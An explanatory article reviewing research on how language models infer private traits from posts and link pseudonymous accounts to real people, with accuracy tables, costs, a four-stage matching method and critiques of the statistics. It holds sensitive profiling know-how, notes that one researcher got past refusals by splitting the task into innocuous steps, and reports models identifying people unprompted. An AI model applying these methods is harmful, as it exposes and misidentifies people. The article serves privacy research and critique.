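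A human reader might not know when the iPhone came out, or might not think to do the subtraction. A language model has learned millions of such facts in training and can apply them to every line it reads.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong guess. If 1 in 100 users of a site is a nurse, the odds that a given user is one are 1 to 99. If nurses are 5 times as likely as other users to mention working several nights in a row, Joanne's first remark raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. If they are 8 times as likely to mention a handover, her mention of one raises the odds to 40 to 99, or 29%. A month later she complains about finishing her "obs" (checks of patients' pulse and temperature) late. If nurses are 20 times as likely to use that word, the odds reach 800 to 99, or 89%.

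These figures are invented, and the real probability would be lower because the clues are related. Still, no single remark came close to revealing Joanne's job.

### The first large test, on Reddit

Older programs could guess an author's age or sex, but only after researchers trained them on labelled examples for each trait. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether ready-made language models could do this without such training. They used 520 random Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and looked for eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

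Two members of the research team read the profiles and wrote down every trait they could infer, scoring each from 1 to 5 for certainty and difficulty. They could use a search engine for the hardest ones. They could also see which Reddit community a comment came from, such as one about Houston, while the researchers gave the models only the text and date. They found 1,184 traits, and the researchers tested the models on the 1,066 that scored at least 3 for certainty.

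The paper's examples are invented but closely based on real comments. In one example of medium difficulty, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade, which suggests a birth year of about 1963. In a harder one, a Swiss student had to do "RS" before university. RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the student is probably a man.

In the best-known example, a commenter complains about an intersection where they always get "stuck there waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand side of the road, and it is particularly associated with Melbourne. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly named the city. Most people outside Australia would read the comment as an ordinary complaint about traffic.

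Staab and colleagues gave nine models each user's comments and asked for three guesses per trait. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the comments, and found almost no sign of it in those they could test.

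According to the researchers, GPT-4 did the work 240 times as fast as people and at a hundredth of the cost. The labelling took people 112 hours, which would cost about $2,240 at $20 an hour, while GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. But GPT-4 handled eight requests at once, so each stream of requests was only about 30 times as fast as one person, and the human labellers also had to score certainty and difficulty.

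Cost matters more than speed to anyone collecting data in bulk. At these rates, profiling a million similar users would cost about $4.3 million with human readers and $38,000 with the 2023 version of GPT-4. OpenAI cut its prices by two-thirds soon afterwards.

An attacker can also get people to reveal clues. Staab and colleagues set up a GPT-4 chatbot that told stories about itself and asked harmless-looking questions, for example about beer or traffic. It talked to 20 users, also simulated by GPT-4, that were told not to reveal where they lived, their age or their sex. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses at these traits were right 59% of the time. Real people might reveal more or less, but Joanne still has reason to be wary of a friendly stranger who keeps asking about her commute.

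### Why removing names and places is not enough

Standard anonymization software removes certain types of words. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool from Microsoft to replace names, places, organizations, events, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks, and it even removed words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring authors' locations fell from about 86% to 55%, although the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place.

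The tool helped most when the text nearly stated the trait. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on five traits that the tool should have hidden.

| Difficulty for human readers | Original text | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

At difficulty 5 the tool barely helped, because the clues were in slang, habits and context. It did better at difficulty 4, where readers often had to look up something like a local event, because it would delete the event's name. A "hook turn" is neither a name nor a place, so this type of software isn't designed to remove it. In Joanne's post, it might delete "fourth" but would probably leave "night" and "handover".

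The companies' own safeguards blocked few requests to profile someone. Meta's models refused none, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, so another safety filter may have caused them.

### A test set of invented people

Staab and colleagues kept their labelled Reddit profiles private to protect the users, so other researchers couldn't repeat the test. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced SynthPAI, a public dataset of comments attributed to fictional people.

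GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each covering the same eight traits and describing the person's writing style. Language models then played these people in simulated Reddit discussions. Each model decided whether its character would be interested in a topic, then replied to comments that the simulation picked partly at random. The models were instructed to reflect the profile strongly without stating the traits. This produced 7,823 comments in 103 discussions. The researchers reviewed every comment by hand and found 1,110 traits that a reader could infer and that matched the profiles.

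People who tried to tell these comments from real ones did barely better than chance. The researchers repeated the earlier experiments on these comments with 18 models and reached the same conclusions as on real Reddit data.

The main advantage of the SynthPAI dataset is that the right answers are certain, because the profiles existed before the comments. Its weakness is that the simulated users were supposed to reveal who they were, while a real person may write 50 comments about football and reveal almost nothing. The dataset is therefore good for comparing methods but of little use for estimating how much a typical user reveals.

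### AutoProfiler

Staab and colleagues gave the model all of a user's comments at once. Du, Li and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents in a system called AutoProfiler, described in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025). The Strategist decides what to do next. The Retriever downloads posts and comments in batches of ten, and the Extractor guesses traits from them, noting its evidence and confidence. The Summarizer adds the guesses to the profile and resolves duplicates and contradictions. The cycle repeats until there are no posts or comments left to read.

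AutoProfiler has no fixed list of traits to look for. Du and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. It inferred about 86 traits per person, including health conditions and family problems. One user gave a clue to his height by wondering whether he would fit into a Miata, a small sports car. Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier. Users who shared more sensitive details tended to share fewer identifying ones.

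The table compares AutoProfiler's accuracy on SynthPAI with Staab and colleagues' results on Reddit.

| Trait | Single request, GPT-4, Reddit | AutoProfiler, GPT-4, SynthPAI | AutoProfiler, GPT-5, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
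| Occupation | 71.6% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

Sex was among the easiest traits to infer in both datasets, and income was the hardest. One reason is that sex had two possible answers, while Staab and colleagues used five income brackets. People also mention a wife or boyfriend in passing more often than a salary. The Reddit figure for income is uncertain because it comes from only 40 users.

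In a test on Twitter users, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and $0.59 per profile. Du and colleagues estimated that a person would take about an hour and cost 50 times as much.

### Later tests

Attackers may not need AutoProfiler's four agents. In Du and colleagues' test on SynthPAI with GPT-4, Staab's single request got 73.9% of occupations right, and AutoProfiler got 95.4%. But *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, a newer model, and found the two methods about equal, at 88.7% for the single request and 88.3% for AutoProfiler. It also accepted some less specific answers, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

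On real Reddit histories, the single request did better than AutoProfiler. Khan and colleagues tested age and sex, which users had stated in labels next to their usernames, after removing comments that stated the answer directly. For the 143 users whom every method could process, the single request was right 94.8% of the time and AutoProfiler 82.2%. AutoProfiler also produced no usable result for 64 of the 208 users, mostly those with long histories. By pasting Joanne's posts into a chatbot, her manager could therefore do much of what these researchers did.

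Khan and colleagues also built a program that records which posts support each guess. For the typical Reddit user, it cited about 3% of their posts. Given only those posts, a model still inferred the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts.

Photos provide further clues. Peng, Huang and colleagues (*What Your Posts Reveal*, 2026) created 50 fictional users with captions and photos, based on patterns they found in 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese network Rednote. The posts revealed 781 traits, but an observer had to combine several posts to infer 63% of them. The researchers planned these clues, so the 63% doesn't show how often this is necessary on real accounts.

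The researchers' system, Argus, used several models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists uncertain guesses and revisits them when a later post supports them. For instance, if a photo shows part of a housing complex's name, Argus can keep its guess about the complex on the list until another picture confirms it. Argus got 71% of the traits at least roughly right, compared with 63% for a single agent with the same search and map tools and 34% for a model that read only the text.

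These percentages count a correct country as a success even if the true answer is a street. Peng and colleagues therefore also used a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to specific and sensitive information:

score = Σ(g × s) / Σs

Here g is how specific a correct guess is, from 0 to 1, and s is how sensitive the trait is, from 1 to 5. Argus scored 0.55, against 0.44 for the single agent. When the researchers switched off its checking step, Argus got more traits roughly right (74%), but its score fell to 0.50 because its guesses were vaguer.

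Models can also infer political views from posts about other subjects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two widely used models reliably did this with text from Reddit and the debating site Debate.org. According to the paper, everyday preferences, such as liking tea or lattes, often correlate with private traits.

Small models that people can download are also improving. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), larger models generally inferred traits better than smaller ones from the same family, but Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Models of this size can run on a good home computer, where no company can watch for misuse.

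### How much the accuracy figures prove

Joanne may reveal less than the people in these studies. Staab and colleagues used comments only from 381 Reddit communities where personal details were likely, such as those for particular cities, new mothers or men with beards. Even there, human readers could infer only 1,184 of the 4,160 traits (eight for each of 520 users), or 28%. They inferred sex for 311 users but income for only 53. GPT-4's 85.5% therefore applies only to traits that a careful person could already infer, not to everything about a random user.

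The labels treated as correct answers in the Reddit study were also guesses, since nobody asked the users. When both labellers read the same profiles, they agreed on 222 of 246 traits. On those 222, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 92.7%, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been the labellers'. But two labellers can agree and still be wrong. If a user pretends to be 70, both labellers and the model may believe it. The same problem affects Du and colleagues' check of 1,000 AutoProfiler guesses from Reddit. Two researchers accepted every guess that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, but they had no independent record of who the users were.

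Staab and colleagues also didn't report how often guessing the most common answer would have been right on their Reddit data, so it is unclear how much better GPT-4 did. However, they tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users from a set with equal numbers of men and women. It correctly identified the sex of 90.2% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best specialized program in a 2018 competition had scored 82.2% on similar data.

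Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age or gender. They then asked Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, to infer three traits, and compared its guesses with information the users had provided. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's results for each group.

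| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |

The messages clearly improved the model's guesses, but for gender and age they helped much less than an accuracy of 76% or 52% might suggest. These figures may not hold for Joanne, because people write differently to a chatbot than on a public profile, and current models are more capable.

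Among users whose gender or country the model inferred correctly and consistently, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. To infer age, it typically needed 70% of a user's messages.

### Guesses based on stereotypes

Zaman and Garimella also studied 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American and current interests as a sign of youth. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It got the country right for only 53% of Pakistani users. When it named a country outside the four in the study, the country was the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.

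Guessing from a stereotype can raise average accuracy while giving the wrong answer for everyone who doesn't fit it. If 90% of the people who ask about a certain type of software are men, a program that guesses "man" every time will be right about 90% of them and wrong about every woman.

Stereotypes can influence what a model assumes about a user even when nobody asks it to profile them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined these assumptions with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state. With one Llama model, the probe never indicated an Asian user in neutral conversations, but it did in 24.6% of cases by the end of conversations with stereotyped content.

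A model may also guess an author's traits without reading any posts. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models described the owners of suspended accounts, apparently inferring gender from their names. One small model never labelled anyone as a woman. If Joanne calls her account "Martin on nights", a model might take her for a man whatever she writes. An observer should check which posts support a guess before believing it.

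### The harm done by wrong guesses

Suppose Joanne's manager asks a chatbot who might have written the posts complaining about staffing. It tells him to look for a man in his fifties, because the posts discuss spreadsheets and old motorcycles. The manager suspects one of Joanne's colleagues and stops giving him extra shifts. The colleague can't defend himself, because he doesn't know he is suspected.

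Automated systems can make the same mistake about many people at once. Zaman and Garimella warn that companies could use inferred traits to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. If a system misclassifies an older engineer as a 25-year-old, or a woman as a man, that person may miss an offer without learning why. Citing the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, Zaman and Garimella argue that European data protection law gives people rights over the data companies collect about them but very little protection against what companies infer.

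Wrong guesses are especially common when a trait is rare. If 1% of a million users have a certain illness, and a program is right about 95% of those who have it and 95% of those who don't, it will correctly flag 9,500 people but also flag 49,500 healthy ones. About 84% of the people it flags will be healthy.

Several traits together are also less reliable than each one alone. If each of eight guesses about Joanne has an 85% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is 0.85^8, or about 27%. An observer who considers only people who match all eight will therefore rule out the real Joanne about three times in four. Even if all eight are right, the profile might fit many people in her region. Desai and colleagues showed that the newest models can sometimes name a prolific writer from a single text, but for most users an observer still has to identify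 the person from a set of traits.

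## Matching a pseudonymous account to a person

Suppose an observer has correctly inferred that a pseudonymous account belongs to a nurse of about 40 who works nights. To identify the account's owner, the observer still has to find the right nurse. The observer could have an AI agent search the web for someone who fits, or compare the account with a large collection of profiles and pick the closest match. Lermen and colleagues tested both methods in February 2026, mostly with models from late 2025.

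Such methods are hard to test because researchers can't check a guess about someone who is really anonymous, and a correct guess could harm that person. Lermen and colleagues therefore mostly used accounts whose owners they could already identify. They hid the link between account and owner and measured how often a model could recover it.

### An AI agent with web search

Hacker News is a forum where programmers and founders discuss technology. The researchers found 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. A model summarized what each user's posts revealed, then removed anything that would lead straight to the user in a web search, such as a handle or personal website. It kept details that fit many people, including universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The name of a local café could stay, because searching for it would not identify the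 user.

The researchers gave each summary to an AI agent and asked who the person was. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

They also tried the agent on two small groups of Reddit users and on scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published.

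| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The last three groups are too small for precise comparisons. One more wrong guess about the career-advice users would have lowered precision from 90% to 82%. The agent found only a quarter of these users, probably because many wrote about software in general terms and did not mention an employer or project. Joanne would be similarly hard to find if she wrote only about nurses' pay and never about her own ward.

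An agent's search also can't connect Joanne's posts to her real name if nothing on the web under that name resembles them.

### Redacted interviews with scientists

The experiment on interviewed scientists comes closest to a real attack, because nobody had published a list of who they were. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about AI at work, including 125 with scientists, after redacting some details. Its AI interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project.

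In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and had a model with web search look for the publications. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Some of the six works were theses or dissertations, which have one author, so finding the work identified the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to those authors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

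In the seventh case, the project described was probably still under review at a journal or conference. The model had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. Li warns that interviews like this one will become easier to identify as the work they describe is published, even though the transcripts don't change.

Some participants had criticized colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, so being identified could embarrass them or damage working relationships. Several revealed little in any one answer, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out more details until the project was recognizable. Joanne could reveal as much in a long comment thread by politely answering each question about her ward.

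Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A spokesperson made the same point about consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026). Li objects that the full consent process is not public and that the interviewer had assured general workforce participants that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them. Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

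Lermen and colleagues then ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had discussed past research. It proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine correct, which is 27% of the 33 scientists and 7% of all 125. They rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted them. As in Li's study, nobody independently confirmed the identities.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced 124 high-confidence results, but in 60 the model had found Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. They repeated the search up to four times and generally accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4%, and the rate was higher among scientists than among other participants. Repeating the search removes unstable guesses, but a wrong name can still be accepted if the model makes the same mistake in three runs.

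### Four stages for searching a large pool

When a model searches the web, it is hard to separate its contribution from the search engine's. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method that looks for matches in a fixed pool of candidates. They call its four stages extract, search, reason and calibrate. Suppose an attacker knows Joanne's old account on a running forum and wants to find her among 50,000 accounts on a site for health workers.

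1. **Extract.** A model reads each account's posts and summarizes the details that could identify its owner. Joanne's summary might mention night shifts, a bad back, running by a river and a sister.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Similar summaries get similar numbers, even if one mentions "back pain" and the other "a slipped disc". A computer can then quickly find the accounts closest to Joanne's.
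3. **Reason.** A language model compares the closest accounts with Joanne's and picks the likeliest. In some of the tests, it could also reject them all, and a stronger model then checked its choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

The search stage makes the method affordable. In their largest test, the researchers compared 987 people with 89,000 accounts, which gives about 88 million possible pairs. A computer can compare that many embeddings cheaply, but having a language model read every pair would cost far too much. A shortlist of 100 accounts per person leaves the model fewer than 100,000 pairs.

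The reasoning stage makes the method more precise. Two nurses who run and have back pain may have very similar embeddings, but a model that compares their summaries may find that one nurse trained in Scotland and the other in Spain.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings. The adapted version compares lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, and gives more weight to rare ones.

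### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

In the largest test, the attacker starts with a real name and looks for that person's pseudonymous account, as a suspicious employer or a stalker might. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for each person's account among about 89,000 active ones.

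The table shows recall, the share of the 987 people whom each method correctly matched, at three levels of precision.

| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attribute matching | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search, then brief reasoning | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search, then longer reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

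With longer reasoning, the method matched about 445 people at 99% precision, with four or five wrong matches. Embedding search alone matched about 43 people at the same precision. It often found similar accounts, but a high similarity score was not reliable evidence that two accounts had the same owner.

Longer reasoning made no difference at 90% precision but helped a lot at 99%. That improvement matters most to an attacker who needs to avoid mistakes, such as someone planning to publish the names.

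The 45.1% figure is uncertain because, in their analysis of different pool sizes, the researchers report 33.0% for what appears to be the same setting, with 89,000 candidates and 99% precision. Both figures are far above what the older method achieved.

### Reddit users who discuss the same films

In the second test, the researchers measured how identification depends on what two accounts have in common. They took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in both the main film community and at least one of five smaller ones, such as one for horror films. They treated each person's posts in the main community as one account and those in the smaller communities as another.

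A model reduced the posts to film titles, opinions and dates, so the matching could not use anyone's job or city. In the researchers' invented example, a model links two accounts because both praise the same actor and the neon lighting in the same rooftop scene. Few people would mention both details, though many might mention one.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
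|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Recall rose steeply with the number of shared films, but only 2.5% of the users had ten or more. The researchers also left out everyone whose two sets of posts had no film in common, since film opinions alone could not match them. The test therefore overstates how often people can be linked by their taste in films. But a real attacker could also use everything else the accounts reveal.

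How easily a model can match someone's two accounts depends on how much their content overlaps, as well as on the number of posts. Joanne could write hundreds of posts about marathons on one account and hundreds about staffing on the other without giving a model much to compare. Mentioning her sister's wedding, her MP3 player and the same injury on both would make the accounts much easier to match.

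### Histories split by a one-year gap

In the third test, the researchers asked whether a model could recognize someone who had left one account and opened another. They took Reddit users with at least 200 comments over three years or more and split each user's history into earlier and later parts. They discarded the comments from the year in between so that the two parts would not refer to the same news or passing events, such as a house move. Each part still contained at least 100 comments.

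The method had to match 5,000 earlier histories to the right ones in a pool of 10,000 later histories, half of which belonged to people who were not among the targets. It matched 67.3% of the users at 90% precision and 38.4% ("a third" in the paper's summary) at 99% precision. The older method, which compared the communities where people had posted, matched 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively.

For about 80% of users, the right history was among the 15 with the most similar embeddings. The model chose only from these 15, so it could not have correctly matched more users than that, however well it reasoned.

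Much of the improvement came from how the method ranked its proposed matches. A model compared two matches at a time and picked the more plausible one. Fifteen rounds of these comparisons produced a ranking, much as a chess tournament ranks its players. This step raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%.

Such a ranking needs many targets, so it suits someone collecting data in bulk better than a manager who wants to identify one person. It also doesn't always improve results, and in the film test the tournament did worse than a stronger model's confidence scores.

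Lermen and colleagues describe the LinkedIn and film tests, but not the split histories, in the abstract listed for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

### What happens in a larger pool

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target. To measure how this affects matching, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller samples of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts, then extrapolated the trend to pool sizes they had not tested. The table gives recall at 90% precision.

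| Candidates | Search and longer reasoning | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0.0% |

The full method's results lie close to a straight line if each step along the axis multiplies the pool by ten:

recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

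Each tenfold increase in the pool of candidates therefore lowers the matching success rate by about 9 percentage points, so a platform with a million users would not be ten times as safe as one with 100,000.

The last two rows are estimates. Nobody ran the method on a million accounts, and the trend may change once the pool contains many accounts that closely resemble each target. For the split Reddit histories, the researchers similarly estimated about 35% recall with a million candidates. They based this on pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and warned that the estimate has large margins of error.

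An attacker can also narrow the list of candidates before starting. If Joanne's posts reveal that she is a nurse in a certain region, the attacker can rule out everyone else, but the remaining people will resemble her more than random users would. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tested software that decides whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. The programs made almost no false matches when the wrong candidates were random, but their false-match rate reached up to 6.5% when the names looked alike. The study covered companies, not people, but similarity could also cause false matches on Joanne's ward, where everyone shares her employer and many share her shifts.

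### When the target isn't in the pool

In the results so far from the three matching tests, every target had an account in the pool. A real attacker can't assume this, because most people with a LinkedIn profile have never posted on Hacker News. Any match for those people would be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. With shorter symbols, it is:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

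- π is the share of targets who have an account in the pool.
- T is the share of those targets whom the attacker matches correctly, which is the recall.
- M is the share of those same targets whom the attacker matches to the wrong account.
- F is the share of targets without an account in the pool for whom the attacker names one anyway.

The fraction is the number of right guesses divided by the number of all guesses. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 targets, finds 45% of those who are in the pool (T = 0.45), and makes a wrong guess for 1% of the targets in the pool and 1% of those outside it (M = F = 0.01).

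| Targets in the pool | Right guesses | Wrong guesses, target in pool | Wrong guesses, target absent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500 | 100 | 0 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 450 | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 45 | 1 | 99 | 31% |

The attacker's method is equally good in all three rows. In the last row, more than two-thirds of the attacker's accusations are false because the method has a 1% chance of making a wrong guess for each of the 9,900 people who can't be found.

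An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimated from the split Reddit histories that even if only 1 target in 10,000 had a match, their method without the tournament could still find about 9% of the targets who had one, at 90% precision.

The experiment was too small to support this estimate. With π = 0.0001 and T = 0.09, a precision of 90% requires F to be about one in a million. The researchers measured F on about 5,000 users who had no match, so a single wrong guess would have put it at about 1 in 5,000. The estimate therefore relies on a threshold at which the method made no wrong guesses about these users. But if the true F were 1 in 10,000, the method would still have a 61% chance of making no wrong guesses about 5,000 users, and its precision would be only about 8%.

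For Joanne, π depends on who is trying to identify her. Her manager recognizes the broken lift and the new rota in the posts, so he can be fairly sure that the author is on his staff list. A stranger comparing the account with a national database of nurses can't be sure that the author is in it. If the posts come from another hospital with a broken lift, even the manager's π is zero, and any employee the model names will be the wrong person.

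### Objections to the tests

Someone who puts a LinkedIn link in a public biography isn't trying to stay anonymous. Such users probably mention their employers and projects more freely than Joanne would, and removing the direct identifiers afterwards doesn't make their posts as guarded as a careful person's. CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* includes the same caveat, and a reader of the researchers' blog post asked whether the results would hold for people actively hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

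Split histories have a different weakness, because both halves come from one account and its owner had no reason to behave differently in the second. Someone with an official account and a secret one may discuss work on one and illness on the other. The one-year gap between the halves removes shared news and passing events, but it doesn't reproduce the effect of someone deliberately keeping two accounts apart.

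The researchers reply that their methods worked in several different settings, each with its own bias. This is good evidence that models can link ordinary accounts. It is much weaker evidence that they can link the accounts of people who follow the precautions for keeping a pseudonym separate, because none of the matching tests included a group of such people.

#### Whether the models remembered the answers

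Reddit and Hacker News posts are probably in the models' training data, so a model might recall who owns an account instead of inferring it. Lermen and colleagues point out that longer reasoning improved the results, which recall alone would not explain. They also suspect that LinkedIn profiles are mostly absent from the training data.

Desai and colleagues later found that longer reasoning also helped a model identify writers without any web access, which weakens the argument about reasoning. To measure the role of memory more directly, Wen and Li had a model write 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. They then asked other models to name the person behind each interview, with and without web search.

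Without search, three models whose weights anyone can download correctly named 15 to 28% of the people. With search, one of them, Kimi K3, correctly named nearly half. In about half of those cases, it searched for the right name before any search result had mentioned it, so it apparently guessed the name from memory and used the web to check it.

Many of these people were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, and a model is more likely to have memorized information about them than about a nurse. The results are therefore less representative of people who have published little under their own name. Identifying someone from memorized information exposes them just as effectively.

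#### Whether the error rate carries over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may exaggerate recall, but argue that the false-positive rate should also apply to real accounts. They reason that a well-calibrated attacker would not make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about a test profile, because the attacker will make no guess when the posts contain too few clues.

Wen and Li's results offer some support for this. On average across all configurations, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. When the models gave a name confidently, they were right 90% of the time for professors and 48% of the time for actors. These figures imply about 6 wrong names per 100 attempts for professors and 6 or 7 for actors, although the actors were much harder to identify.

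But the actors also show why a stable false-positive rate doesn't guarantee reliable accusations. With so few right answers, the same number of wrong ones made up half of all answers. In the earlier example, if careful posting cuts T from 45% to 5% while M and F stay at 1%, precision falls from 98% to 83% when every target is in the pool. When only one in ten targets is in the pool, precision falls from 82% to 33%. The 99% precision in the LinkedIn test therefore may not hold for people who reveal less, even if the researchers are right about the false-positive rate.

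The rate of false matches may also rise as a profile grows. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) tested how well language models decide whether a new record belongs to an existing profile. One model wrongly accepted 4.5% of non-matching records when the profile contained one record, but 36.8% when it contained 16. The profiles were not social media accounts, but a long posting history could have the same effect by giving a model more coincidences to mistake for evidence.

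Calibration also varies between models. In Wen and Li's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when it gave a name with "very high" confidence, but only 44% of the time when it gave one with "high" confidence. Researchers can choose a good threshold because they know the right answers, but a manager with one suspicious account doesn't, so he can't tell whether "high" means a 97% or a 44% chance of being right.

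These problems limit what the percentages prove about careful users, but the main finding still holds. Methods that start from ordinary text can now link many accounts that older methods could not, for a few dollars. Li's study and the work of Wen and Li support the same conclusion for interviews, although neither repeated the large matching tests on social media accounts.

### Limits on scraping and other mitigations

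Lermen and colleagues say in a blog post about their paper that restricting access to data is the most effective short-term mitigation. They recommend that platforms limit how fast software can request user data, detect automated copying, and restrict bulk exports.

These limits mainly hinder attackers who need a large candidate pool. If a platform let each visitor read 500 accounts a day, one visitor would need about six months to copy 89,000. An attacker could spread the work over many accounts or connections, but that would cost more and be easier to notice. The web-searching agent needs only one person's posts, so the same limit would not stop Joanne's manager from copying four years of her posts in an evening.

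Limits also can't protect data that has already left the platform. The researchers took their split Reddit histories from comment archives that anyone could download. Stricter rules would protect Joanne's future posts, but perhaps not her old ones. The rules would also make it harder for outside researchers to study the platform, including those who measure this risk.

AI companies can train their models to refuse requests to identify people, and can monitor for users who make such requests. In a small check for The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, GPT-5 Pro and Claude refused to identify the owner of a profile on the gaming platform Steam. DeepSeek and the AI agent Manus tried but found nothing useful.

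Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals will stop a determined attacker. Summarizing a profile, computing embeddings and ranking candidates each look like ordinary work when requested separately. Li got past the safeguards by splitting the task this way. No company monitors the models that people run on their own computers, and users can remove those models' safeguards.

Instructing models to protect privacy helps, but not consistently. Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone in 143 interviews where at least one model had previously identified the interviewee, and average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. However, in 37% of the cases where a model then gave no name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. Many of the answers without a name still described the person's job and other distinctive details, which could be enough for a reader to identify them.

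A model may also identify someone without being asked. Wen and Li cite *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), which found that this can happen during apparently harmless data analysis. A filter that looks only for requests to unmask people would miss such cases.

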